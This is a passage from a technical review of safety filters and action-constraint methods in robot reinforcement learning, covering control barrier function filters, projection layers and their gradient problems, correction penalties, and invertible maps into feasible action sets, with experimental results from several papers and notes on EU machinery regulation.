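Total violations fell by 92% with the better version, but nearly all of that drop came from the torque limits, which simple clipping of the command could also enforce. For joint speed, where the filter depends on its model of the robot, the violation rate fell by 24% with one version and rose by 26% with the other. The runs lasted only about a minute each, so differences of this size may not mean much. In simulation, where the model matches the robot, both versions eliminated violations.

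This agrees with the paper's analysis. If unmodeled forces change a joint's acceleration by at most δ, a joint that starts within its speed limit can exceed it by at most δ/λ. With δ = 2 rad/s² and λ = 20, that is 0.1 rad/s. The filter therefore guarantees that any violation is small, provided that δ is known and the quadratic program has a solution.

A full cycle took about 0.35 milliseconds on average for the humanoid's 19 joints, well within the controller's 2.5 milliseconds per step. The filter changed the torques by 2.6 Nm on average, taking all joints together, but by up to 39 Nm at the peak, and by up to 273 Nm in the version that minimizes the change in acceleration. The biggest changes came when a foot hit the ground. Even a CBF limit that tightens gradually doesn't prevent a sudden correction if the state changes suddenly.

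The researchers studied falls only in simulation. They commanded high walking speeds and ended each trial at a fall or a safety violation. The unfiltered policy broke a joint limit in 84% of trials and had a collision in the other 16%, after a median of 2.59 seconds. With the filter, there were no violations, but every trial ended in a fall after about 3 seconds. The unfiltered policy lasted about as long when violations did not end the trial, so the filter did not cause earlier falls. It also did not prevent falls, because balance was not among its constraints.

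On uneven simulated terrain, the constraints sometimes conflicted and the program had no solution, at a rate of about 5% with the torque version and 11% with the acceleration version. The controller then either damped the motion or let the policy act with clipped torques, and the guarantee no longer held. Only 42 to 53% of trials under the filter ended in falls. The damping variants never reached the time limit, so the rest of their trials must have ended in violations.

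### Training with the filter in place

A policy trained without its safety filter can repeatedly propose the same unsafe action. Oh and colleagues cite earlier studies in which this produced "chattering", a back-and-forth between the policy's proposed actions and the filter's overrides. The obvious remedy is to leave the filter on during training, so that the policy learns from the corrected motion and its reward. Critics object that this restricts exploration and lowers the performance the policy can reach.

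Oh and colleagues prove that the best achievable return need not suffer. Let Ω* be the largest set of states from which some choice of actions avoids failure forever (a maximal control invariant set). Their perfect filter has two properties in every state of Ω*:

- Whatever the raw action a, the executed action φ(s, a) keeps the robot in Ω*.
- If a itself keeps the robot in Ω*, then φ(s, a) = a.

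From the learner's side, the filter is part of the environment. When the policy chooses action a in state s, the robot executes φ(s, a) and receives reward r(s, φ(s, a)). Every filtered policy is safe, so none can have a higher return than the best safe policy. The filter leaves the best safe policy unchanged, so the highest return achievable with the filter equals that policy's return. If training gets within ε of this maximum, the policy and filter together are within ε of the best safe policy's return.

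The theorem assumes that every episode starts in Ω*, rewards are bounded, the dynamics and rewards don't change over time, and a perfect filter exists and doesn't change either. The same filter must also run after training. A learning algorithm that converges on ordinary problems of this kind also converges with the filter, but the theorem gives no convergence guarantee for other algorithms. Oh and colleagues leave open how fast learning is with the filter. Action aliasing, where many raw actions lead to the same executed action and the learner cannot tell them apart, can slow learning.

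The CBF filter for the joint is not perfect in this sense, because it rules out some safe speeds. Such a filter still protects the robot, but it may exclude the best safe policy. A table tennis robot that has to swing close to its joint limits would lose more performance than a robot that works in the middle of its range. The complaint about cautious filters is therefore valid, but it applies to how a filter is designed rather than to filtering in general.

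In the experiments, a simulated car from Safety Gymnasium had to reach a goal among four pillars or drive fast around a circle inside a square wall. Because no exact filter was available, Oh and colleagues trained a value network and a backup policy and built two filters from them. The first accepted or rejected an action based on the value network's output. The second simulated the proposed action followed by the backup policy, and accepted the action only if the car reached a known safe state such as a stop. They trained a SAC policy under each filter and compared the results with CPO, the cost-budget method from the previous section, and with plain SAC with episodes that ended at a violation.

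| Method | Violations while learning the task | Return on Goal | Return on Circle |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC with simulating filter | none in five runs per task | about the same as plain SAC | highest |
| SAC with value-network filter | some, but fewer than both unfiltered methods | about the same as plain SAC | about the same as plain SAC |
| Plain SAC | most on Circle | matched by both filtered versions | below the simulating filter |
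| CPO | most on Goal | much lower within the budget, equal after longer training | very low within the budget, then about the same as plain SAC |

The budget was 100,000 steps for Goal and 150,000 for Circle. These results support the theorem, at least on two small tasks with fixed obstacles. The advantage over CPO in learning speed is probably partly due to SAC, since plain SAC also converged within the budget. The zero in the table covers only the training of the task policy. The filter's own networks had to be trained in the simulator first, but only once, because the same filter can be used for any number of tasks as long as the robot's dynamics and the definition of failure stay the same.

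### Filters that are themselves learned

The two filters in this experiment used the same learned backup, but only the one that simulated the backup's outcome eliminated violations. An imperfect backup is acceptable if a reliable simulation shows that it works from the state in question. On a real robot, the simulation also has errors, and in a cluttered scene there may be no adequate model, in which case the filter has to rely on the value network.

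*CrossSafe* (Tabbara, Yang and Sibai, 2026) tested this harder case in simulation. The researchers trained a single filter for several two-armed robots, using camera images, depth and a description of each robot's links. If the value network gave a proposed action a negative score, the filter replaced it with one from a learned safe policy. They tested the filter on five robots and five tasks, such as stacking bowls, using a motion planner that ignored a box placed in its path.

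Without the filter, the robots or the objects they held hit the box in 64.1% of episodes. The filter reduced this to 39.8% for robots it had trained on and 49.8% for a robot it had not. Results varied widely between robots. For one robot in the training set, collisions fell from 66.4% to 13.3%, but for the Piper they rose from 51.6% to 56.0% when the filter had trained only on the other four robots. The filter reduces risk but does not enforce a hard constraint, and Tabbara and colleagues state that it gives no formal guarantee.

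The training may be part of the reason. The learning target discounts later margins with γ = 0.9, so a collision ten steps (0.4 seconds) ahead has a weight of only 0.9¹⁰, about 0.35, in the estimate. The filter can then approve an action that already makes a collision unavoidable.

The filter also reduced task performance. Success fell from 32.2% to 23.7% on the training robots and to 29.4% on the new one. The planner computed a new path after every intervention, so a policy's unfamiliarity with the filter cannot explain the loss. One evaluation took 73 milliseconds on an Nvidia A40 graphics card, longer than the 40 milliseconds available at the control rate of 25 steps per second. A large pretrained vision and robot-state model took most of that time, and the added safety networks took only about 13 milliseconds. The learned filter solves no optimization problem, but it took about 200 times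 as long as the quadratic program on the humanoid.

### Independence and the machinery rules

The best argument for an external filter is that an engineer can verify it without looking inside the policy. For the joint, this means checking one inequality and the model it relies on, whatever network supplies the raw action. The engineer can also add limits after training. On the H1, Acc-CBF-QP enforced joint speed limits and extra self-collision limits that the policy's training had not included. A learned filter loses much of the advantage in verification because its networks are as hard to inspect as the policy.

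Safety standards for industrial robots also set separate requirements for safety functions. IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots* explains the 2025 edition of ISO 10218, the main international standard. Each safety function has a default performance level, a grade for how reliably the control system carries it out. An emergency stop needs level c, while a protective stop and the function that keeps reduced speed at or below 250 mm/s need the stricter level d. A designer may choose a different level after a more thorough risk assessment. The 2011 edition of the part on robots required only a few safety functions, and the new one requires more than 20, according to Machine Design's *Warning! Explicit Content*.

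It would be hard to demonstrate such a level for a learned policy, which is a reason to keep these functions outside the policy. But a separate filter is not automatically a rated safety function. The timing test of Acc-CBF-QP, for example, ran on an ordinary Intel processor.

In the European Union, a robot built to the new standard is presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers. This presumption has applied under the 2006 Machinery Directive since 7 September 2026. The Machinery Regulation (2023/1230) replaces that directive on 20 January 2027. The regulation lists "software ensuring safety functions" among safety components, so it can cover a filter that protects people.

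The Regulation treats learning components more strictly. If a safety component has "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" based on machine learning, the manufacturer must use a conformity procedure that involves an outside assessment body. The annexes that use this phrase do not define it, so it is open to dispute whether it covers a network whose weights stay fixed after training.

For any control system, the manufacturer must set the limits of the safety functions in a risk assessment. Neither the machine nor its operators may change settings or rules in a way that could create a hazard, and this prohibition explicitly covers the learning phase. A self-evolving control system must also keep the machine within its defined task and movement space, record data on safety-related decisions and allow correction at all times. These provisions do not require a separate filter, but one with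 fixed limits that learning cannot alter is a direct way to meet them.

Under the European Union's Digital Omnibus on AI, in force since 27 July 2026, the technical requirements for AI safety functions in machines will come from the Machinery Regulation instead of directly from the AI Act. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) explains that manufacturers should therefore not, in principle, need a separate assessment under each law. The European Commission has to add the AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation so that they apply by 2 August 2028. From January 2027 until those requirements apply, a learned filter that performs a safety function has to meet the Regulation's existing ones.

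## What makes a constraint part of the policy, tested on projection

When a safety filter runs directly after a policy network, the motors receive the same command whether or not the designer counts the filter as part of the policy. A definition of a built-in constraint therefore has to refer to the output rather than the layout of the software.

A constraint is built into the policy if the policy's output is feasible in every state s that has a nonempty feasible action set A(s), for every setting of the network's weights θ. For a stochastic policy, this means

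P[ a ∈ A(s) ] = 1 for a drawn from π_θ(· | s), whatever θ is.

The condition on the weights excludes policies that satisfy the constraint only because of training. A policy trained with a penalty may respect an end stop with its final weights, but it did not with the random weights it started from. With a built-in constraint, training affects how well the robot performs its task but not whether its commands are feasible. The definition depends on the model the designer used to compute A(s), and it gives no guarantee in states where A(s) is empty.

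It is also easy to satisfy. For the braking joint of the earlier sections, full braking is feasible whenever any action is, so a policy that always outputs −10 rad/s² qualifies. It is useless, because it leaves nothing to learn. A built-in constraint needs three more properties to work well with reinforcement learning:

- The policy can produce every feasible action, or come arbitrarily close to it. Otherwise the best action may be out of reach.
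- Different raw actions give different executed actions. Otherwise action aliasing can slow learning.
- The learning algorithm can compute useful gradients and, for a stochastic policy, the probability density of the executed action.

Kiemel and Kröger's rule has all three. At 2.4 rad/s, it turns the network's output m into a = −8.71 + 1.29m, so each m between −1 and 1 gives a different acceleration, and the slope is 1.29. At 2.449 rad/s, only −10 is feasible, so any rule must map every m to the same acceleration. Projection, the most common way to make a network's output feasible, is a harder case.

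### Projection as the last layer

A projection layer replaces the raw action u with the closest feasible action, which for a single joint means clipping u to the feasible interval. At 2.4 rad/s that interval is [−10, −7.42], so every raw action between −7.42 and 10, or 87% of the motor's range, becomes −7.42.

The layer satisfies the definition, and it can produce every feasible action because it leaves feasible actions unchanged. But it does not keep different raw actions apart, and this affects the gradients. Suppose the best acceleration is −9 and the network outputs u = 0. The robot executes −7.42, and the critic's slope at that point correctly indicates that stronger braking would earn more. For a deterministic policy, the learning algorithm converts this slope into a change in the weights by the chain rule:

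∇J(θ) = E[ ∂q/∂a · ∂a/∂u · ∂u/∂θ ].

The middle factor is how much the executed action changes when the raw action changes. With clipping, it is 1 if u lies inside the feasible interval and 0 if u lies outside. At u = 0 the product is zero, so this state contributes nothing to the update, whatever the critic's slope. Lin, Hung and colleagues (2021) named this the zero-gradient problem in *Escaping from Zero Gradient*. They expect it to be worst early in training, when raw actions are likely to be far from the feasible set.

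With several joints, a projection may remove only part of the gradient. Suppose two joints share the limit a₁ + a₂ ≤ 4. The raw action (6, 2) exceeds it by 4, and the closest feasible action is (4, 0). The raw actions (5, 1) and (7, 3) also become (4, 0). The Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of the executed action with respect to the raw action, is

½ · [ 1 −1 ; −1 1 ].

The matrix preserves a change along the boundary, such as (1, −1), and cancels a change across it, such as (1, 1), so it is rank-deficient. The policy can learn to slide along the limit, but it gets no signal to move back inside. At a corner where two limits both apply, such as a₁ ≤ 4 and a₂ ≤ 0, every entry of the matrix is zero.

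Projection also causes a problem with densities for stochastic policies. If the network's Gaussian has mean −7 and standard deviation 1, then 66% of its samples lie above −7.42, and projection moves them all to exactly −7.42. The executed action has no ordinary density at that value, because the single value has a positive probability. SAC needs the density to calculate entropy, a measure of randomness that it rewards to encourage exploration. *Benchmarking Actor-Critic Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Robotics Control with Action Constraints* (Kasaura, Miura and colleagues, 2023) concludes that combining SAC with a closest-point projection inside the policy may not be feasible.

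### The same projection in two places

The alternative is to leave the projection outside the policy as a separate filter and let the algorithm learn its effects from experience. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025) worked out how these two placements of the same projection differ.

In the environment version, the projection is part of the environment, as in the theorem of Oh and colleagues. A critic that takes actions as input then learns q(s, u) for raw actions u. In the policy version, such a critic learns q(s, a) only for executed actions a, and if the policy is deterministic, the algorithm differentiates through the projection. The robot is equally safe in both versions. The analysis assumes that the feasible set is convex, so that the closest feasible action is unique, and it covers only states where the set is nonempty.

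The best achievable return is also the same, because any behavior possible in one version is possible in the other.

For some algorithms, the learning is identical too. Advantage actor-critic (A2C), a simpler relative of PPO, trains a stochastic policy with a critic that estimates the value of a state without taking an action as input. Its update multiplies ∇ log π(u | s) by the advantage, calculated from rewards and state values. Gros, Zanon and Bemporad proved in 2020 that the probability of the raw action gives an unbiased gradient for a projected policy, so A2C doesn't require the density of the executed action. Both versions use the same states, raw actions and rewards, so they make the same updates and, if they start from the same weights, end with the same network.

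Action aliasing can still slow A2C down. If the Gaussian for the joint has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, almost every sample becomes −7.42, and the results contain no information about which way to move the mean. With a mean of −7, about a third of the samples fall inside the feasible interval and show whether braking harder increases the reward.

With deterministic policies, the two versions differ because the critic usually takes the action as an input. In the environment version, all raw actions above −7.42 have the same consequences, so the correct q(s, u) has zero slope there. In the policy version, the critic's slope is informative, but the rank-deficient Jacobian cancels the part that points across the boundary.

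A perfect critic would make these two losses equally harmful. A real critic is a network fitted to samples, and it may extend the trend from inside the feasible interval some way beyond −7.42, giving the policy a slope to follow. But the zeros in the Jacobian are exact at every update. Markgraf and colleagues therefore expected aliasing to do more damage in the policy version.

### Penalties on the size of a correction

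The usual remedy in the environment version is to subtract a penalty proportional to the squared correction:

r(s, a) − w ‖u − a‖²,

where a is the projection of u. For the joint at u = 0 with w = 0.5, the penalty is 0.5 × 7.42², or about 27.5. It shrinks steadily as u approaches −7.42, so the critic is no longer flat.

The choice of w is less critical than the size of a penalty for violations, because the robot stays within its limits whatever w is. In principle, the penalty scaled by w does not lower the best return of a deterministic policy, since the network can output the best feasible action directly and incur no penalty. A Gaussian policy does incur one if the best action lies on the boundary, because about half of its samples then fall outside the feasible set.

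In the policy version, a penalty in the reward cannot fix the Jacobian, so the update needs an extra term that bypasses the projection. Markgraf and colleagues compared two such terms. One is a per-sample loss from earlier work, which pulls each raw action directly toward its projection. It accounts only for the current correction, and it can bring a raw action to the boundary but not into the interior.

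The other is their own proposal, a penalty critic. This second critic estimates the discounted sum of all future corrections that follow a raw action, and the policy learns to lower that estimate while raising the ordinary return. It can steer the policy away from an action that needs no correction now but leads to large ones later.

### Four tasks and two algorithms

The experiments used A2C and TD3 (twin delayed deep deterministic policy gradient), a common algorithm for deterministic policies. The four simulated tasks were to balance a pendulum, stabilize a quadrotor, steer a point-like robot around obstacles, and run a building's battery and heat pump. Each method had seven training runs, each tested on ten seeds. Each remedy had four possible weights between 0.1 and 2.

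The table shows TD3's mean return with the best weight for each remedy. Returns closer to zero are better. The last column is the unmodified policy version's computing time divided by the unmodified environment version's.

| Task | Environment | Policy | Environment, reward penalty | Policy, per-sample loss | Policy, penalty critic | Time ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | −11.5 | −10.5 | −13.2 | −8.1 | −7.5 | 6.0 |
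| Quadrotor | −49.4 | −66.3 | −42.8 | −49.3 | −44.3 | 12.0 |
| Obstacles | −34.2 | −51.3 | −32.7 | −26.1 | −31.0 | 3.6 |
| Building | −16.1 | −26.5 | −18.7 | −13.6 | −12.6 | 12.3 |

Without a remedy, the policy version was slightly better on the pendulum and clearly worse on the other three tasks, where several training runs failed to converge. With A2C, the two versions had identical returns on every task, as the theory requires.

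In statistical tests, with at least one of its two remedies, the policy version always caught up with or surpassed the environment version with a penalty. The table somewhat overstates how well the remedies did, because each had four chances to do well and the unmodified methods had one. The results also vary widely; the best return on the obstacle task, −26.1, has a standard deviation of 18.

The extra computing time comes from differentiating through an optimization problem at every update. With the remedies included, the policy version took 3.6 to 12.5 times as long. The obstacle task needed the least extra time because its projection only has to place one action inside a known set. In the other three tasks, the projection has to ensure that all the states the system might reach in the next step are in a safe set.

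The number of corrections shows how much a policy can come to depend on its projection. On the quadrotor, the unmodified policy version needed about 200 corrections per test episode and the environment version 194. A reward penalty with w = 2 reduced this to 46. In the policy version, the per-sample loss raised the return almost as much as the best remedy in the table for that version but still left 193 corrections, which is consistent with its inability to move actions into the interior.

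Penalties can also do harm. On the pendulum, TD3's environment version already needed almost no corrections, and a penalty with w = 2 lowered its return from −11.5 to −45.5. On the obstacle task, where the best safe actions usually lie on the boundary, the same weight lowered A2C's return from −19.5 to −56.1 and raised the number of corrections from 57 to 100 per episode. But penalties helped A2C on the pendulum, where its return rose from −177 without a remedy to −24.6 with the best reward penalty and −7.1 with the best per-sample loss.

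Moving a projection into the policy therefore does not by itself improve learning. With A2C it changes nothing, and with TD3 it made learning worse on three of four tasks and slower on all of them. The improvements came from added terms that bypass the projection.

### How projection layers developed

Researchers had put projections at the end of policy networks for years before this comparison. In *OptLayer*, Pham, De Magistris and Tachibana (2017) used a quadratic program to find the action closest to the network's output that satisfied 36 limits on joint position, speed and torque and 20 limits that prevent collisions. They trained a simulated six-joint industrial arm to reach targets near an obstacle and compared four ways to update the network.

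| Actions used in the update | Episodes to an average reward of 700 |
|---|---|
| Raw actions, without the projection | 5,350 |
| Raw actions, with the projection | 4,950 |
| Executed actions only | not reached in 7,000 |
| Raw actions with a cost for violations, then executed actions | 3,250 |

All three methods with the projection avoided collisions throughout training. The projection added about 4 milliseconds per step, but the method in the last row learned so much faster that it still took the least time overall, 5 hours 48 minutes compared with 7 hours 53 minutes without the projection.

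Pham and colleagues think learning from executed actions alone failed because these actions were at first too far from the raw ones to represent the policy. In the joint example, a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 would almost never produce −7.42, so treating −7.42 as a typical sample badly distorts the update.

OptLayer's experiments did not train through the projection, although later papers cite it as an example of doing so. The quadratic program was differentiable, but Pham and colleagues left using its gradient to future work. Their plain method, which trains on raw actions, treats the projection as part of the environment. Their best method adds a penalty and a second update.

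Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces*, replaced the quadratic program with a formula. Let c(s) be a quantity that must stay below C, such as a measure of closeness to a wall. A small network learns from 1,000 episodes of random actions how the next value depends on the action:

c(s′) ≈ c(s) + g(s)·a.

If no more than one limit is active at a time, the closest action that satisfies this approximate constraint is

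a = u − max(0, (g·u + c(s) − C) / (g·g)) g.

Dalal and colleagues tested the layer on a ball and a spaceship that had to stay between walls. There were no violations in ten runs on each of four tasks, while training with a penalty near the walls led to many. This experimental result is not a guarantee, because the layer enforces a learned approximation of the constraint. They also left a margin, so corrections began before the object reached a wall.

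Dalal and colleagues listed as an advantage that their layer is differentiable "almost everywhere, as is ReLu". ReLU, the function max(0, x), is common in neural networks. Lin and colleagues later used the same comparison to explain the zero-gradient problem. If actions must not be negative, the projection is a ReLU, whose slope is zero for every negative input. This problem probably affected Dalal and colleagues' layer less because the walls restricted the action only in part of the space.

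### Learning without the projection's derivative

Lin and colleagues measured the problem on a task that distributes 150 bicycles among five stations. With a projection layer, the gradient with respect to the raw action was close to zero for most of training, while the gradient with respect to the projected action was never close to zero.

Their method, neural Frank-Wolfe policy optimization, does not differentiate the projection. It projects the raw action u to a and takes the critic's slope there. It then finds the feasible action c that lies furthest in the direction of that slope, and sets a target a short way toward it:

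ã = a + α(c − a).

Finally, it changes the weights to reduce (u − ã)². For the joint at u = 0, the projection gives a = −7.42. If the critic assigns a higher value to stronger braking, c is −10, and with α = 0.05 the target ã is −7.55. The update therefore pushes the network's output from 0 toward the feasible interval.

On HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner with a limit on the total power of its joints, the Frank-Wolfe method reached a return of 6,513. DDPG, the predecessor of TD3, reached 1,399 with a projection layer and 2,747 with a projection outside the network. Only 3% of the Frank-Wolfe policy's raw actions needed correction.

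Lin and colleagues themselves describe a weakness in the comparison with the outside projection. The critic learned from executed actions, but the policy update used the critic's slope at raw actions, mostly in regions where the critic had no data. In the environment version, by contrast, the critic also learns from raw actions.

Kasaura and colleagues tested how much this matters. Their benchmark covered 13 algorithms on four simulated robots, with ten runs for each combination. The optimization layers were too slow for the usual batch sizes, so every method in the table used smaller batches of 16. Each robot has a limit on the total power of its joints. Higher returns are better.

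| TD3 with | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mismatched critic | 4,108 | 3,166 | 2,138 |
| Projection in the environment | 5,826 | 3,193 | 3,409 |
| Projection in the environment, penalty | 6,787 | 3,247 | 3,767 |
| Projection in the policy | 7,053 | 3,154 | 2,837 |
| Projection in the policy, penalty | 7,306 | 3,290 | 3,292 |
| Frank-Wolfe | 5,984 | 3,041 | 3,644 |

The mismatched critic was by far the worst on HalfCheetah and Walker. The policy version of the projection did better on HalfCheetah, while the environment version did better on Walker. Adding a penalty helped both versions on all three robots. With normal batch sizes on HalfCheetah, Frank-Wolfe scored 6,213, only slightly above the mismatched critic's 6,062 and well below the environment version's 8,255. It was the best of the TD3 methods on Reacher, a simple two-joint arm, but it ran slowly with large batches.

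Kasaura and colleagues recommend SAC with the projection in the environment as a good first choice because it was among the top three methods in most of their conditions, needs little computation and is easy to implement. Their 2023 findings agree with the later theory, although their benchmark covered a wider range of action constraints than Markgraf and colleagues tested, and the policy version did better on HalfCheetah in their benchmark.

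### Clipping for force limits

Recent work on assembly robots suggests that using the projection during training matters more than differentiating through it. Bagci and Bi limit contact force with a projection that needs no optimization solver. In their model, the controller's force along each axis is W = ma + c, where a is the action and c changes with the robot's position error, speed and previous command. Requiring −b ≤ W ≤ b limits a to the interval from (−b − c)/m to (b − c)/m. With m = 10, c = 6 and b = 4, the interval is [−1, −0.2], so even a = 0 would exceed the force limit. Two more intervals limit the approach speed and keep the formula valid, and the projection clips each coordinate of the action to the range shared by all three. The interval arithmetic takes less than 0.4 milliseconds for 128 simulated robots at once.

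Although the clipping is applied in a layer after the policy, training treats it as part of the environment. The learner stores each raw action with what happened after clipping, and its planner compares sampled sequences of raw actions, so it doesn't need the derivative of the clipping. In a second system, based on PPO, the update uses the probability of the raw action.

Bagci and Bi compared training with the projection against adding it only at test time. Training with the projection raised the share of attempts that succeeded within the force limit by 37.8 percentage points for meshing gears and 42.3 points for threading a nut. With a limit of 5 N, the final rates were 97.6% for inserting a peg, 92.4% for gears and 89.9% for nuts, all in simulation.

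The mathematical guarantee covers the force that the controller model predicts. It holds in full only when the intervals overlap; otherwise, the controller applies the limits in a fixed order. To extend the guarantee to the measured force, the researchers estimated a safety margin in separate runs. For the peg, the margin was 0.784 N, which left 4.216 N for the modeled force.

### Avoiding the pile-up at the boundary

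Clipping still sends many raw actions to the same value. For stochastic policies, *Improving Stochastic Action-Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Truncated Distributions* avoids this by cutting the Gaussian off at the edge of the feasible set and rescaling the rest. The density of a feasible action becomes π(a | s)/Z, where Z is the probability that the original Gaussian falls inside the set. For the joint, whose Gaussian has mean −7 and standard deviation 1, Z is about 0.34, and no single acceleration has a nonzero probability.

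Z has an exact formula for an interval but not for most sets in several dimensions. For those sets, the method estimates Z from boxes that fit inside and around the set. Earlier work had left Z out of the updates, which severely reduced performance.

Drawing until a sample is feasible can also take too long. If the joint's Gaussian has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, only about 6 in 100 trillion draws are feasible. After a fixed number of failed draws, the method switches to a random walk inside the feasible set.

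Kasaura and colleagues point to another way to avoid the problem. The rule that makes raw actions feasible does not have to choose the closest feasible action, because a learning algorithm can adjust its raw actions to whatever rule is applied to them. *Soft-Radial Projection for Constrained End-to-End Learning* (2026), for example, maps every raw action into the interior of the feasible set along a ray from an anchor point.

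## Invertible maps into the feasible action set

A designer can stretch or shrink the network's whole output range to fit the feasible set, whereas projection moves infeasible raw actions to the boundary. If no two raw actions map to the same executed action, the map has an inverse and action aliasing cannot occur. The executed action also keeps an ordinary probability density, which it loses under projection.

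### Squashing and its density correction

When the limits never change, the tanh function from the first section is an invertible map into the feasible action set. The network's Gaussian produces a raw action u, and the joint's acceleration is a = 10z, where z = tanh u.

SAC needs the density of a, which differs from the density of u because tanh stretches some parts of the range and compresses others. Near u = 0, a small change in u changes a by ten times as much. At u = 2, the factor is only 0.71. In general the slope is 10(1 − z²), and dividing the Gaussian density N(u) by this slope gives

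log π(a | s) = log N(u) − log(1 − z²) − log 10.

The correction can reverse which of two actions has the higher density. For a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the density at u = 0 is 7.4 times the density at u = 2. But the density of the corresponding accelerations is 0.040 at 0 rad/s² and 0.076 at 9.64 rad/s², because tanh squeezes many raw actions into the last part of the motor's range. Without the correction, SAC could keep raising its entropy bonus by widening the Gaussian, while the executed accelerations clustered near −10 and 10 rad/s².

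PPO can omit the correction because it uses only the ratio between an action's new and old probabilities. The correction does not depend on the network's weights, so it cancels in that ratio.

### Rescaling each joint's interval

When the limits change with the state, z can mark a position within the current feasible interval. For the braking joint at 2.4 rad/s, this gives the rule from the previous section,

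a = −8.71 + 1.29z, for z in [−1, 1].

The density correction now contains log 1.29 in place of log 10, so the same raw Gaussian produces an action distribution with 2.05 less entropy than at 1 rad/s. Because SAC also rewards entropy at later steps, it slightly favors policies that stay in states where the joint has more room. Measuring the entropy of z instead removes this effect, and the action stays feasible either way.

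Rescaling is simple once the interval is known, but finding the interval is harder when jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes, is also limited. A joint then cannot switch to full braking at once. The klimits library by Kiemel and Kröger computes the range of safe accelerations under limits on position, speed, acceleration and jerk. For each limit, it finds the highest acceleration that still allows the joint to stay within that limit, and the smallest of these values becomes the upper end of the interval. For a position limit, this is the acceleration after which the hardest permitted braking brings the joint to rest exactly at the limit.

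The network chooses an acceleration only at fixed moments, so the braking maneuver can change phase only at those moments. The library first solves for the ideal switching times, then moves them to the next decision step and solves again. Kiemel and Kröger compared the library with Reflexxes, an established trajectory library that assumes continuous control. At 300 decisions a second, the two gave almost identical motions. At ten a second, the Reflexxes motion exceeded both the position and speed limits, and at four a second it stopped short of the maximum position.

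They then trained a simulated seven-joint KUKA arm with PPO to move all its joints as fast as possible, a task that rewards working close to the limits. One penalty method set the reward to zero when the arm violated a constraint. The other reduced the reward gradually once a joint passed half its maximum position or speed. The table shows results from 1,000 episodes per method. The best possible average speed on this scale is 0.92.

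| Method | Speed at 240 Hz | Episodes with a violation | Speed at 20 Hz | Episodes with a violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interval rescaling | 0.91 | 0% | 0.88 | 0% |
| Gradual penalty | 0.51 | 8.0% | 0.44 | 1.2% |
| Zero reward at a violation | 0.71 | 52.7% | 0.58 | 41.5% |

The rescaled policy was faster and had no violations. This task favors it, since a gradual penalty discourages the motions that the task rewards. The experiment also tested only two penalty designs, and a better-tuned one might have narrowed the gap in speed.

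A second task, balancing a ball on a moving plate, shows that the guarantee covers the commanded accelerations but not the arm's exact motion. The joint controllers smooth out rapid changes, so they follow commands more accurately when the policy makes decisions less often. When the ball had to stay in place, the policy succeeded in 99.4% of episodes at 20 Hz but only 0.5% at 240 Hz. The 20 Hz policy also worked on a real arm.

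Computing the interval takes 111 microseconds per joint. *TrueÆdapt*, the forerunner of this method, stayed within its limits on speed, acceleration and jerk in a test of more than 100,000 simulated trajectories, but it did not explicitly enforce position limits.

Separate intervals cannot express a limit that several quantities share. Kiemel and Kröger point out that torque limits and collisions couple the joints, so one joint's available range depends on what the others do. A similar problem arises within a single joint if the policy chooses both a target position and a target speed, because the reachable speeds depend on the chosen position.

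### A radial map between convex sets

Feasible Action for Optimal Control (FAOC), the method that Richter and colleagues published in July 2026, extends rescaling to convex sets in any number of dimensions. The network's output, after tanh, is a point x in a fixed set such as the square [−1, 1]². The map sends it to a point y in the current feasible set in three steps:

1. Draw a ray from the center x_c of the square through x, and find the factor α by which the distance from the center must grow to reach the edge.
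2. Draw a ray in the same direction from a point y_c inside the feasible set, and find the multiple β of x − x_c at which it reaches that set's edge.
3. Set y = y_c + (β/α)(x − x_c).

A point halfway from the center to the edge of the square therefore lands halfway to the edge of the feasible set.

Take the point (0.5, 0.5) and the feasible set

|y₁| ≤ 4, |y₂| ≤ 1, y₁ + 4y₂ ≤ 4.

This is a rectangle, 8 wide and 2 high, with its upper right corner cut off. Both centers are at the origin. In the square, the ray reaches the edge at (1, 1), so α = 2. In the feasible set, the ray consists of the points (0.5β, 0.5β). The first limit allows β up to 8 and the second up to 2. The third requires 0.5β + 2β ≤ 4, so β can be at most 1.6. This is the smallest of the three values, and the result is

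y = (1.6/2) · (0.5, 0.5) = (0.4, 0.4).

The point (0.4, 0.4) lies halfway from the origin to the slanted edge at (0.8, 0.8). The inverse map sends it to the point halfway to the edge of the square in the same direction, which is (0.5, 0.5).

This works for every point because a ray from inside a bounded convex set crosses the edge exactly once, so a direction and a fraction of the distance to the edge identify one point in each set. The proof requires both sets to be closed, bounded and convex and to have an interior. The braking joint's interval has no interior at 2.449 rad/s, where it shrinks to a single value.

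In n dimensions, the map multiplies the volume of a small region by (β/α)ⁿ, because β/α is constant along each ray. The density correction divides by this factor. Around the example point the factor is 0.8² = 0.64, so the density there increases by a factor of 1/0.64.

### Why samples crowd together

In the same example, the point (1, 0) has an α of 1 and a β of 4, so the map multiplies areas along the horizontal axis by 16 instead of 0.64. If the network's outputs are spread evenly over the square, the feasible actions near (0.4, 0.4) are 25 times as dense as those along the horizontal axis.

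The effect is easy to measure in the left half of the feasible set, a rectangle 4 wide and 2 high. The map leaves half of the samples from the left half of the square, those with |x₂| > |x₁|, where they are. In total, 67% of the left half's samples land in the quarter of the rectangle nearest the center. A learner therefore needs many more attempts to explore the far end, even though it can reach every action there.

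Richter and colleagues propose two corrections, both of which turn the ray before the second step. The area-matching correction, which works in two dimensions, sets the new direction so that the share of the feasible set's area swept out up to it equals the share of the square's area swept out up to the original direction. Samples spread evenly over the square then reach each range of directions in proportion to the feasible set's area in that range. The calculation requires the exact shape of the set and becomes impractical in more dimensions.

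The linear correction works in any number of dimensions. It approximates both sets by ellipses (ellipsoids in higher dimensions) and multiplies x − x_c by the matrix that turns one into the other. In the example, a circle can stand for the square and, ignoring the cut corner, an ellipse four times as wide as it is high can stand for the feasible set. The correction then multiplies the first coordinate by 4, so the direction (0.5, 0.5) becomes (2, 0.5). The new ray meets the slanted edge at β = 1, and the result is (1, 0.25).

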